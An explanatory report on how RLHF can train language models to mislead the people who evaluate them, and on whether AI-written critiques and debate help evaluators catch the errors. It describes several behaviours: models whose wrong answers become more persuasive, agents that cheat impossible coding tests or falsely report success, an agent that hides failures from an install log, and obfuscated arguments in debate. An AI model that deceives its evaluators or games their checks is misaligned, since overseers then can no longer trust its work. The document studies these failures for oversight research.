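# Training against human evaluators, and the errors that AI-assisted checking misses

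## Human approval as a training signal, and AI help for the people who give it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. On hard tasks they often can't, and training can then favor answers that only look right. One proposed remedy is to give evaluators AI help, such as a written critique of the answer.

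*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes two wrong programs that human evaluators tested and accepted. The first was for an exercise about a cinema that sells tickets at 25 rubles. Each person in the queue holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the clerk starts with an empty till. The program has to work out whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change. A model that had gone through RLHF wrote a wrong program, but it passed all five tests written by the evaluator, a student with experience in Python, who accepted it. The model had also got the exercise wrong before RLHF, but that program contained a line that could look up a customer from before the start of the queue, and the evaluator caught that easily. On another problem, a wrong program passed all four of the evaluator's tests and the evaluator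 marked it as certainly correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem.

These evaluators had ten minutes per program. In a pilot study they wrote 2.4 tests per program on average, with small and simple inputs, whereas the problems came with about 34 tests each.

### How RLHF works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect answers to many prompts, and ask people which of two answers is better. They ask for comparisons partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

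The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so two answers with equal scores have an even chance, and a wide gap in scores makes the choice nearly certain. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these chances match the choices that people made.

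In the last step the model in training, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting too far:

training score = r − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The cycle repeats many times, and no person needs to read the answers that the reward model scores. Developers work this way because human judgments are expensive. As of 2026, a single human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, by Lambert's estimate, while an AI model can supply one for less than a cent. For the same reason, many developers also let an AI model do some or all of the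 rating, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### Correctness, approval and the proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called "reward": correctness, human approval and the training proxy. Correctness is what the developers want, such as a program that works on every valid input or an answer about a story that is true to the story. Measuring it requires either experts with no time limit or a large set of tests, which is too expensive at scale. Human approval is the judgment of an actual evaluator who has a few minutes to decide. The training proxy is the number used to update the policy, usually the reward model's score.

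Approval differs from correctness because evaluators take shortcuts. They overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model, which serves as a proxy for approval, is a statistical fit to a limited set of ratings, so it will give high scores to some things that no person would like. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because of a quirk in the reward model. But the reward model also reproduces the evaluators' mistakes. If people tend to trust answers that quote statistics, a reward model fitted to their ratings will score such answers highly, and a policy trained on those scores will quote more statistics, whether or not they are real.

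When the policy exploits a quirk that only the reward model has, it tends to produce gibberish or padding, and a developer who reads a few samples will notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer whose summaries scored high on word overlap but were barely readable. A weakness that the reward model shares with people is harder to catch, because the developer reading the samples has it too.

Researchers dispute how strongly ordinary RLHF pushes models toward misleading people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll object that the experiment's training setup cut off many of the texts and programming problems partway through. They still accept the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that something similar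 has happened in products.

The best-known product case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks the new ratings, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode is evidence that approval can differ from quality, but because the ratings came from ordinary users saying what they liked rather than evaluators checking for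 errors, it doesn't show whether people accepted more wrong answers.

### Better answers or more convincing ones

Three measures of an evaluator's verdicts are useful. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator accepts. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator judges incorrectly, either by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. The false-acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts.

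Suppose an evaluator judges 100 outputs before training and 100 after. The invented numbers below illustrate three possible effects of training.

| | Before training | After: better answers | After: wrong answers more convincing | After: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Correct and accepted | 40 | 56 | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 12 | 28 | 20 |
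| Approval rate | 60% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 26% | 38% | 32% |
| False-acceptance rate | 40% | 40% | 56% | 50% |

The approval rate rises from 60% to 68% in all three cases, so a developer who watches only that rate cannot tell them apart. The developer also needs to know which outputs were correct, which is why so many of the experiments use exam questions, programming problems and mathematics.

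In the last column, the evaluator has become worse at catching errors but accepts no more wrong answers than before, because there are fewer of them. Accepted answers are even slightly more reliable, with 20 in 68 wrong instead of 20 in 60. That might satisfy someone who just wants to use the answers, but it should not satisfy someone who relies on human checking as a safeguard, because the evaluator now catches only half of the wrong answers, down from 60%.

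The false-acceptance rate can also rise without any answer becoming more persuasive. Suppose the evaluator catches 30 of 50 wrong answers and accepts the other 20, and training then corrects 20 of the 30 it caught. The evaluator still accepts the same 20 wrong answers, but only 30 wrong answers remain, so the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

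### Forms of assistance

Assistance is AI-produced material given to an evaluator and meant to improve their verdict. Research on it is part of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors find hard to judge.

The simplest form of AI help is a critique, in which a model called a critic reads the question and the answer and writes down a fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to do this. In one example, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a kind and quiet king, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, which an evaluator can confirm from the end of the passage, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

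Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. In their version, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version closer to critique, in which one player writes a solution, the other argues that it is wrong, and a weaker AI model judges. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to the solution, its writer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. The critic therefore gains by exposing faults that the judge can recognize, but also by persuading the judge that a correct solution is wrong.

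In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two other forms of AI help that don't name a fault. With candidate answers, the evaluator sees up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and picks one. The idea is that a wrong answer may be easier to recognize next to a right one. With subtasks, the model splits the problem into parts, suggests editable answers to those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to the evaluator. This is related to iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions.

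Critiques, and much of debate, rely on the hope that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. In the cinema exercise, a critic could supply a single queue for which the program gives the wrong result. The evaluator could then work through that queue by hand, run the program and see the mismatch. Saunders and colleagues also used logic puzzles in which the answer must make every clause of a long formula true. A critique names one clause that the answer leaves false, so the checker has to read only that clause.

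This advantage depends on the critic being right and on the fault being something one can point to. Critics can invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, and an evaluator who believes an invented problem will reject a correct answer. A critic can also miss a fault or fail to put it into words, and the answer then looks faultless. If a research report's evidence doesn't quite support its conclusion, judging the criticism may take nearly as much expertise as writing it.

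### Which grows faster

Training can raise the false-acceptance rate because selecting for approval also selects for the errors that evaluators miss. Growing capability can raise it further, since stronger models produce longer and more intricate work, which is harder to check. The same capability can also improve the AI critic that helps evaluators, while their unaided skill stays about the same. The net effect depends on whether this assistance lowers the false-acceptance rate by more than training and growing capability raise it.

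In the table's third case, training raises the rate from 40% to 56%. Assistance makes up for this only if it brings the rate back to 40% or below on the trained policy's wrong answers. A critic's good results on the old model's errors don't establish that, because the trained policy makes different errors, ones that evaluators missed during training. If the critic also helps the evaluator during training, the policy trains against both and may find errors that both miss. No experiment has yet combined human evaluators, training, assistance and a range of model strengths.

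RLHF is now only one part of how developers train models, which in a way makes evaluator error a more pressing problem. Lambert describes the newer method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. This suits mathematics and code, and leaves human and AI judges with the work that has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. On such tasks a developer can't watch accuracy during training and stop when it peaks. Kenton's group expect that developers may use one generation of models to judge the next, and observe that exploitation of the judge gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Developers also still use human ratings, and Lambert reports that companies often regard them as a major technical advantage. Shi and colleagues argue that oversight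 of AI still ultimately depends on human judgment, while outputs get longer and more complex with every generation.

Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make human evaluation harder. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that judging an agent's full output directly would be very difficult even for an expert. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry in particular about AI agents that do safety research. They argue that optimizing this work for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite developers' own figures from spring 2026, which show that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks elicit more of this behavior,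 so these rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

AI help for human evaluators has mostly been limited to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production.

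## Theoretical reasons why training for approval favours errors that checkers miss

Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong and 20% are subtly wrong. An evaluator accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 70% of the subtly wrong ones. The numbers are invented, but the effect they illustrate doesn't depend on their exact values.

Of 100 outputs, the evaluator accepts 45 + 3 + 14 = 62. The crudest way to train on approval is to make the model produce each type of output in the same proportion as among those 62. Correct outputs then rise from 50% to 45/62, or 73%, of the total. Before training, the evaluator accepted 17 of the 50 wrong outputs, a false-acceptance rate of 34%. After training, 14 of every 17 wrong outputs are subtle. If the evaluator accepts each type at the same rate as before, the false-acceptance rate rises to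 (3 × 10% + 14 × 70%) / 17, or 59%.

One step has made the model more accurate and its remaining errors harder to catch, because the evaluator filtered out 27 of the 30 obvious errors but only 6 of the 20 subtle ones.

With a critic's help, the evaluator might accept only 5% of obvious errors and 35% of subtle errors, while still accepting 90% of correct outputs. The false-acceptance rate then starts at 17%, half the rate without the critic. After one round of selection, 84% of outputs are correct and the false-acceptance rate is 30%. The critic lowers the rate both before and after selection but doesn't stop it from rising, because selection now favours errors that get past the evaluator and the critic together.

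### Repeated selection

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times in small steps. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where that leads for GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to one question and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. The shares of different types of answer then follow a version of the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection:

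change in p_i = p_i · (f_i − f̄),

where p_i is the share of outputs of type i, f_i is the average score of that type, and f̄ is the average score of all outputs. A type grows while it scores above the average and shrinks once it scores below.

In the example, the average acceptance rate is 62% at first, so subtle errors, which are accepted 70% of the time, become more common along with correct answers. After one round the average is 82%, so subtle errors start to decline, and correct answers eventually dominate. On a question that the model never answers correctly, the average never exceeds 70%, and subtle errors dominate instead. The table shows both cases for the unaided evaluator, with the second starting from 60% obvious and 40% subtle errors.

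| Rounds of selection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can answer: correct | 50% | 73% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Model can answer: subtly wrong | 20% | 23% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Model cannot answer: subtly wrong | 40% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| False-acceptance rate, both cases | 34% | 59% | 68% | 70% | 70% |

Rad and colleagues call the obstacle in the second case a support barrier. This kind of training reweights answers that the model already gives sometimes, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

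The false-acceptance rate is the same in both cases because it depends only on the mix of wrong answers. But where the model can answer, few errors remain, and the evaluator accepts 70% of them. Where it can't, the evaluator accepts 70 of every 100 outputs, up from 34, all of them wrong.

Any experiment on this subject mixes the two cases, and its headline result depends on the proportion. With half of each, correctness doubles from 25% to 50%, approval rises from 48% to 80%, and false acceptance rises from 34% to 70%. The same evaluator and training would look successful on easier questions, but on harder ones approval would rise sharply while correctness stayed flat. Wen and colleagues' rate comes closer to isolating the second case because it counts only questions whose answers stayed wrong through training. The critic again lowers the level that this rate approaches, from 70% to 35%.

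### When wrong answers are the more convincing ones

Correct answers come to dominate only if the evaluator accepts them more often than any type of wrong answer. Suppose the evaluator accepts 95% of subtle errors instead of 70%, perhaps because they are written more confidently than the correct answers. The share of correct answers still rises at first, from 50% to 69% after two rounds, but then it falls. It is back at 50% after 17 rounds and continues to fall toward zero.

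Rad and colleagues summarize a checker by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, correctness rises during training when J is positive and collapses when J is negative, and random checking errors mostly affect how fast this happens. They trained a small model to write Python while randomly injecting errors into the checking, and found the turning point at J = 0, as predicted. In the 95% example, J starts at 0.46 but eventually turns negative, because the false-acceptance rate rises as the mix of errors changes.

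Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and found a similar divide. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong acceptances can stall or ruin training if the policy can learn to trigger them, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

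A weak checker doesn't always make training collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training with test suites that were already weak, rather than suites with injected errors. The share of programs that wrongly passed did not grow in any of three model families, although close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. Human mistakes are probably closer to exploitable errors than to random ones, since evaluators tend to take the same shortcuts.

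The example also understates the problem in one respect, because the evaluator judges each output afresh every round. If the same outputs fooled the evaluator every time, one round would leave only outputs that it accepts. The false-acceptance rate would then be 100%, and correctness would stay at 73% however long training continued. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same ceiling for models that keep trying until an answer passes a checker, since extra attempts can't remove the wrong answers that pass.

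### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a rise and fall like the one in the 95% example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on these, and optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

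They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy's top-scoring one is the output. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

R_bon(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gold score, with the starting policy's score set at zero. The distance d is √KL(π ‖ π_init), where π is the optimized policy, π_init is the starting policy, and KL is the same measure of drift as in the RLHF penalty. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, with α setting the early gain and β setting how quickly further optimization erodes it. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the policy is worse than the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

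Larger proxies lost accuracy more slowly as policies were trained against them. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy gained less from training. This is at most weak evidence that stronger models don't exploit their evaluators more, because it comes from only two sizes of GPT-3-era model. Gao and colleagues also warn that the pattern may break once models can actively manipulate the proxy.

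Later work extended the curves. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of data. In their account the achievable gain grows roughly as

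√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the policy may travel. The logarithm makes human feedback an expensive safeguard. To support twice as much optimization, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, and the gain would rise by only about 40%.

All three studies use a model in place of the human, so they can measure how far the proxy departs from approval but not where approval departs from correctness. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and mention labelers who choose options that only appear to match their intent. Their formula also implies that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during training adds β_RL · d · log k to the final gold score. Fresh labels from the same people would contain the same mistakes, so retraining would not reduce the subtle errors in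 the example.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse at all. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, since no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable: cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

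They proved that if the policy may randomize freely among actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Other unhackable proxies exist when the policy must come from a finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line.

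Approval in the original example is hackable because a policy with 80% correct and 20% obviously wrong outputs gets 74% approval, while one with 50% correct and 50% subtly wrong outputs gets 80%. Yet repeated selection led to correct answers wherever the model could give them. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if fully optimizing it produces a policy worse than a reference policy. By that standard, approval in the original example is safe when the model can answer, and hackable when the evaluator accepts 95% of subtle errors. Neither definition covers the problem that arises on questions the model cannot answer.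 Correctness is zero before and after training, so training does no harm by that measure, even though the evaluator accepts twice as many wrong answers afterwards.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators miss some errors only because they can't see the evidence. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell, however carefully they read it, whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely will rate this log above one that shows an error message, and RLHF then teaches the agent to hide its errors.

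Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF would favor with a truly optimal one. They measure how much better a policy's behavior looks to the evaluator than it is (overestimation) and how much worse it looks (underestimation). The RLHF policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation and higher apparent reward than the optimal policy. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation but lower true reward, like a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. If each situation always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to an optimal policy that looks worse.

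A developer could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. In three of four small test cases, a reward model that accounted for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy, and ordinary RLHF did not. But sometimes the ratings don't contain the information this correction needs. A successful installation looks the same with or without the error-hiding command, so no number of ratings can reveal how much the evaluator would mind the command.

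A critic's ability to catch errors therefore depends on what it can see as well as on its skill. To point out the hidden failure, it has to see the commands and not only the log that the evaluator reads.

### Wrong arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Even with full access, a critic may be unable to locate the fault. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. The debater with the wrong answer could often build what *Debate update* calls an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find.

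In their recipe, the debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily. The debater doesn't know which assumptions are false, so questioning the debater won't expose the error.

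Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. The opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic can also say about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to distrust the factoring trick, but they saw no obvious way to tell the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones.

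An earlier reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), limits the honest side's work to a polynomial number of steps. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses the advantage of focusing on one small part.

### The prover-estimator reply

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. It works as follows.

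1. The prover answers the question and divides the argument for the answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator has put its probability too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim that remains.

In each round, the prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it correctly says whether the estimate was too high or too low, and the estimator loses the same amount. Suppose that one of q subclaims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator assigns each a 1/q probability of being false. The prover can't do better than pick one at random. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 1/q, so obfuscation earns it almost nothing.

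The guarantee for an honest prover depends on how stable its argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ · ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Then ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of a fatal flaw in each study gives at most a 20% chance that the majority flips. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the result is wrong can be as high as 100%. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For two rounds, that is on the order of 16 debates for the drug question and 10,000 for the proof.

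Without stability, the protocol still protects against wrong answers but may reject correct ones. Beth Barnes raises this objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language summary of the work. Barnes admires the mathematics but doesn't think the protocol solves the original physics examples, because it excludes any argument in which small errors can accumulate. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

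The result rests on further assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The estimator must have access to what the prover knows, and Irving concedes that a stronger or very different prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator can't counter. Training must find a good estimator, but the proof shows only that one exists, by constructing it using the true answers. The person who judges the final claim must also judge it correctly.

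### Errors that critic and evaluator share

Assistance can't remove an error that everyone involved makes. In the same comments, Charlie Steiner asks what would happen if people always rated claims with a positive tone as probable. Irving replies that such a systematic bias can make the scheme fail even if the debate training works, and calls it a big issue.

In the selection example, a critic helps less after training if it misses the same errors as the evaluator. The critic described earlier halved the chance that the evaluator would accept each subtle error, from 70% to 35%. A second critic could always expose half of the subtle errors and never notice the other half, which the evaluator would still accept 70% of the time. On the original outputs, both critics give a false-acceptance rate of 17%. After one round of selection, the rate is 30% with the first critic and 59% with the second,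 the same as with no critic. The second critic still improves the model, because fewer wrong outputs survive selection, but it no longer helps the evaluator catch those that do.

A test on fixed answers can't distinguish these critics unless it records which errors each one misses. Theory can't determine how much the errors of people and AI critics overlap. For AI judges alone, Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together amount to only about two independent votes.

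Experiments are also needed to measure how often evaluators accept the most convincing wrong answers compared with correct ones, how many questions the model can't answer correctly, and how both change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which an AI checker rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Nobody knows how common obfuscated arguments are in practice. Irving thinks the debate experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect them. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question. These would test whether a protocol finds the right answer very reliably, a much higher bar than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

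## The human study of RLHF on reading comprehension and programming

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF, one answering reading comprehension questions and the other solving programming problems. The study, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, took about 150 hours of human evaluation. After RLHF, people accepted far more of the models' wrong answers, but the models were hardly any better at the tasks.

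They call this effect "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry, because developers don't aim for it. In most earlier experiments, researchers made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training one to write insecure code whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. These experiments show that a model can mislead people, but not whether ordinary training would make it do so.

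### The two tasks

The reading questions come from *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The passages include science fiction stories, magazine articles and parts of a book about open access publishing. They average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answer to each question.

Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to the correct one and the wrong one that received the most votes. The model picks an option and writes an argument for it. The output counts as correct if the option is right, regardless of the argument's quality.

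The programming problems come from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises. The model reads a problem and writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test supplied with the problem.

### The models and their rewards

For reading, the researchers trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized the models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using one reward for programming and two alternative rewards for reading.

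The first reward for the reading comprehension task came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of answers with supporting arguments, some written by people and some by GPT-4. These judges had no time limit.

The second reading reward came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. Developers widely use Chatbot Arena votes to compare their models, so this reward is the closest of the three to what a developer might use.

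There weren't enough human ratings of programs to fit a reward model. Since evaluators in the pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

This reward estimates human approval. When the researchers compared it with the evaluators' verdicts, the correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, so the two simple tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person did. Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A model trained on this reward was therefore learning to score well on a measure that matched evaluators' verdicts more closely than correctness did.

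### The evaluators

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. After a practice round of ten questions, they kept 35 and dropped those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept ten. Those dropped included people who submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's and people who rejected programs after testing them with badly formatted inputs. This screening probably left evaluators who were harder to fool than an unscreened group.

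Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes to review the passage, the question, both options, and the model's answer and argument. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs they chose. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and none of them judged the same question twice.

Evaluators rated the likelihood that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

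For reading, a correct verdict earned $3 and any other verdict $1.50. For programming, the pay also depended on confidence:

| Programming verdict | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing with 75% confidence, and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

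### What changed after training

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Of these, 200 were split equally between questions the model got right both before and after training and questions it got wrong both times. The other 50 were questions it got right only before or only after training. The researchers reweighted the verdicts so that approval, correctness and the evaluation error rate would reflect an ordinary mix of questions. They calculated the false-acceptance rate using only the questions the model got wrong both times, about 100 in each comparison.

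| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, a relative increase of between 50% and 62%.

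These figures also make it possible to work out where the extra approvals went. As shares of all outputs,

change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in approval + change in error − change in correctness) / 2,

change in correct outputs accepted = (change in approval − change in error + change in correctness) / 2.

For the general reading reward, the first formula gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points and the second gives 0.1, so nearly all of the rise in approval came from wrong answers. Assuming correctness was unchanged in the other two comparisons, the same holds for programming, where accepted wrong programs rose by about 14 points and accepted correct ones stayed level. Under the same assumption, the modest 6-point rise in approval for the task-specific reading reward combines a rise of about 11 points in accepted wrong answers with a fall of about 5 in accepted correct ones. Evaluators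 became worse at recognizing right answers as well as wrong ones.

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time. That is worse than chance, although some of these errors were correct answers that the evaluators said they were unsure about. Their error rate on the model's answers before training was already above 40%, which is close to guessing. Few people can read a 4,000-word passage in three minutes, so the evaluators presumably relied heavily on the model's argument.

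The reading result is a cleaner measure of persuasion than the programming result. Each reading question had only two options, so a model that was wrong both before and after training picked the same wrong option each time. Only its argument could have changed, and evaluators accepted the new arguments much more often. But two wrong programs for the same problem can differ in how wrong they are. One of the wrong programs described at the start of this report passed about a quarter of the official tests, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed none. Evaluators may therefore have accepted more wrong programs after training partly because some were closer to working.

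With 100 questions and one verdict per output, the margin of error for each rise would be about 13 points in either direction. All three rises are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise for fine comparisons between them.

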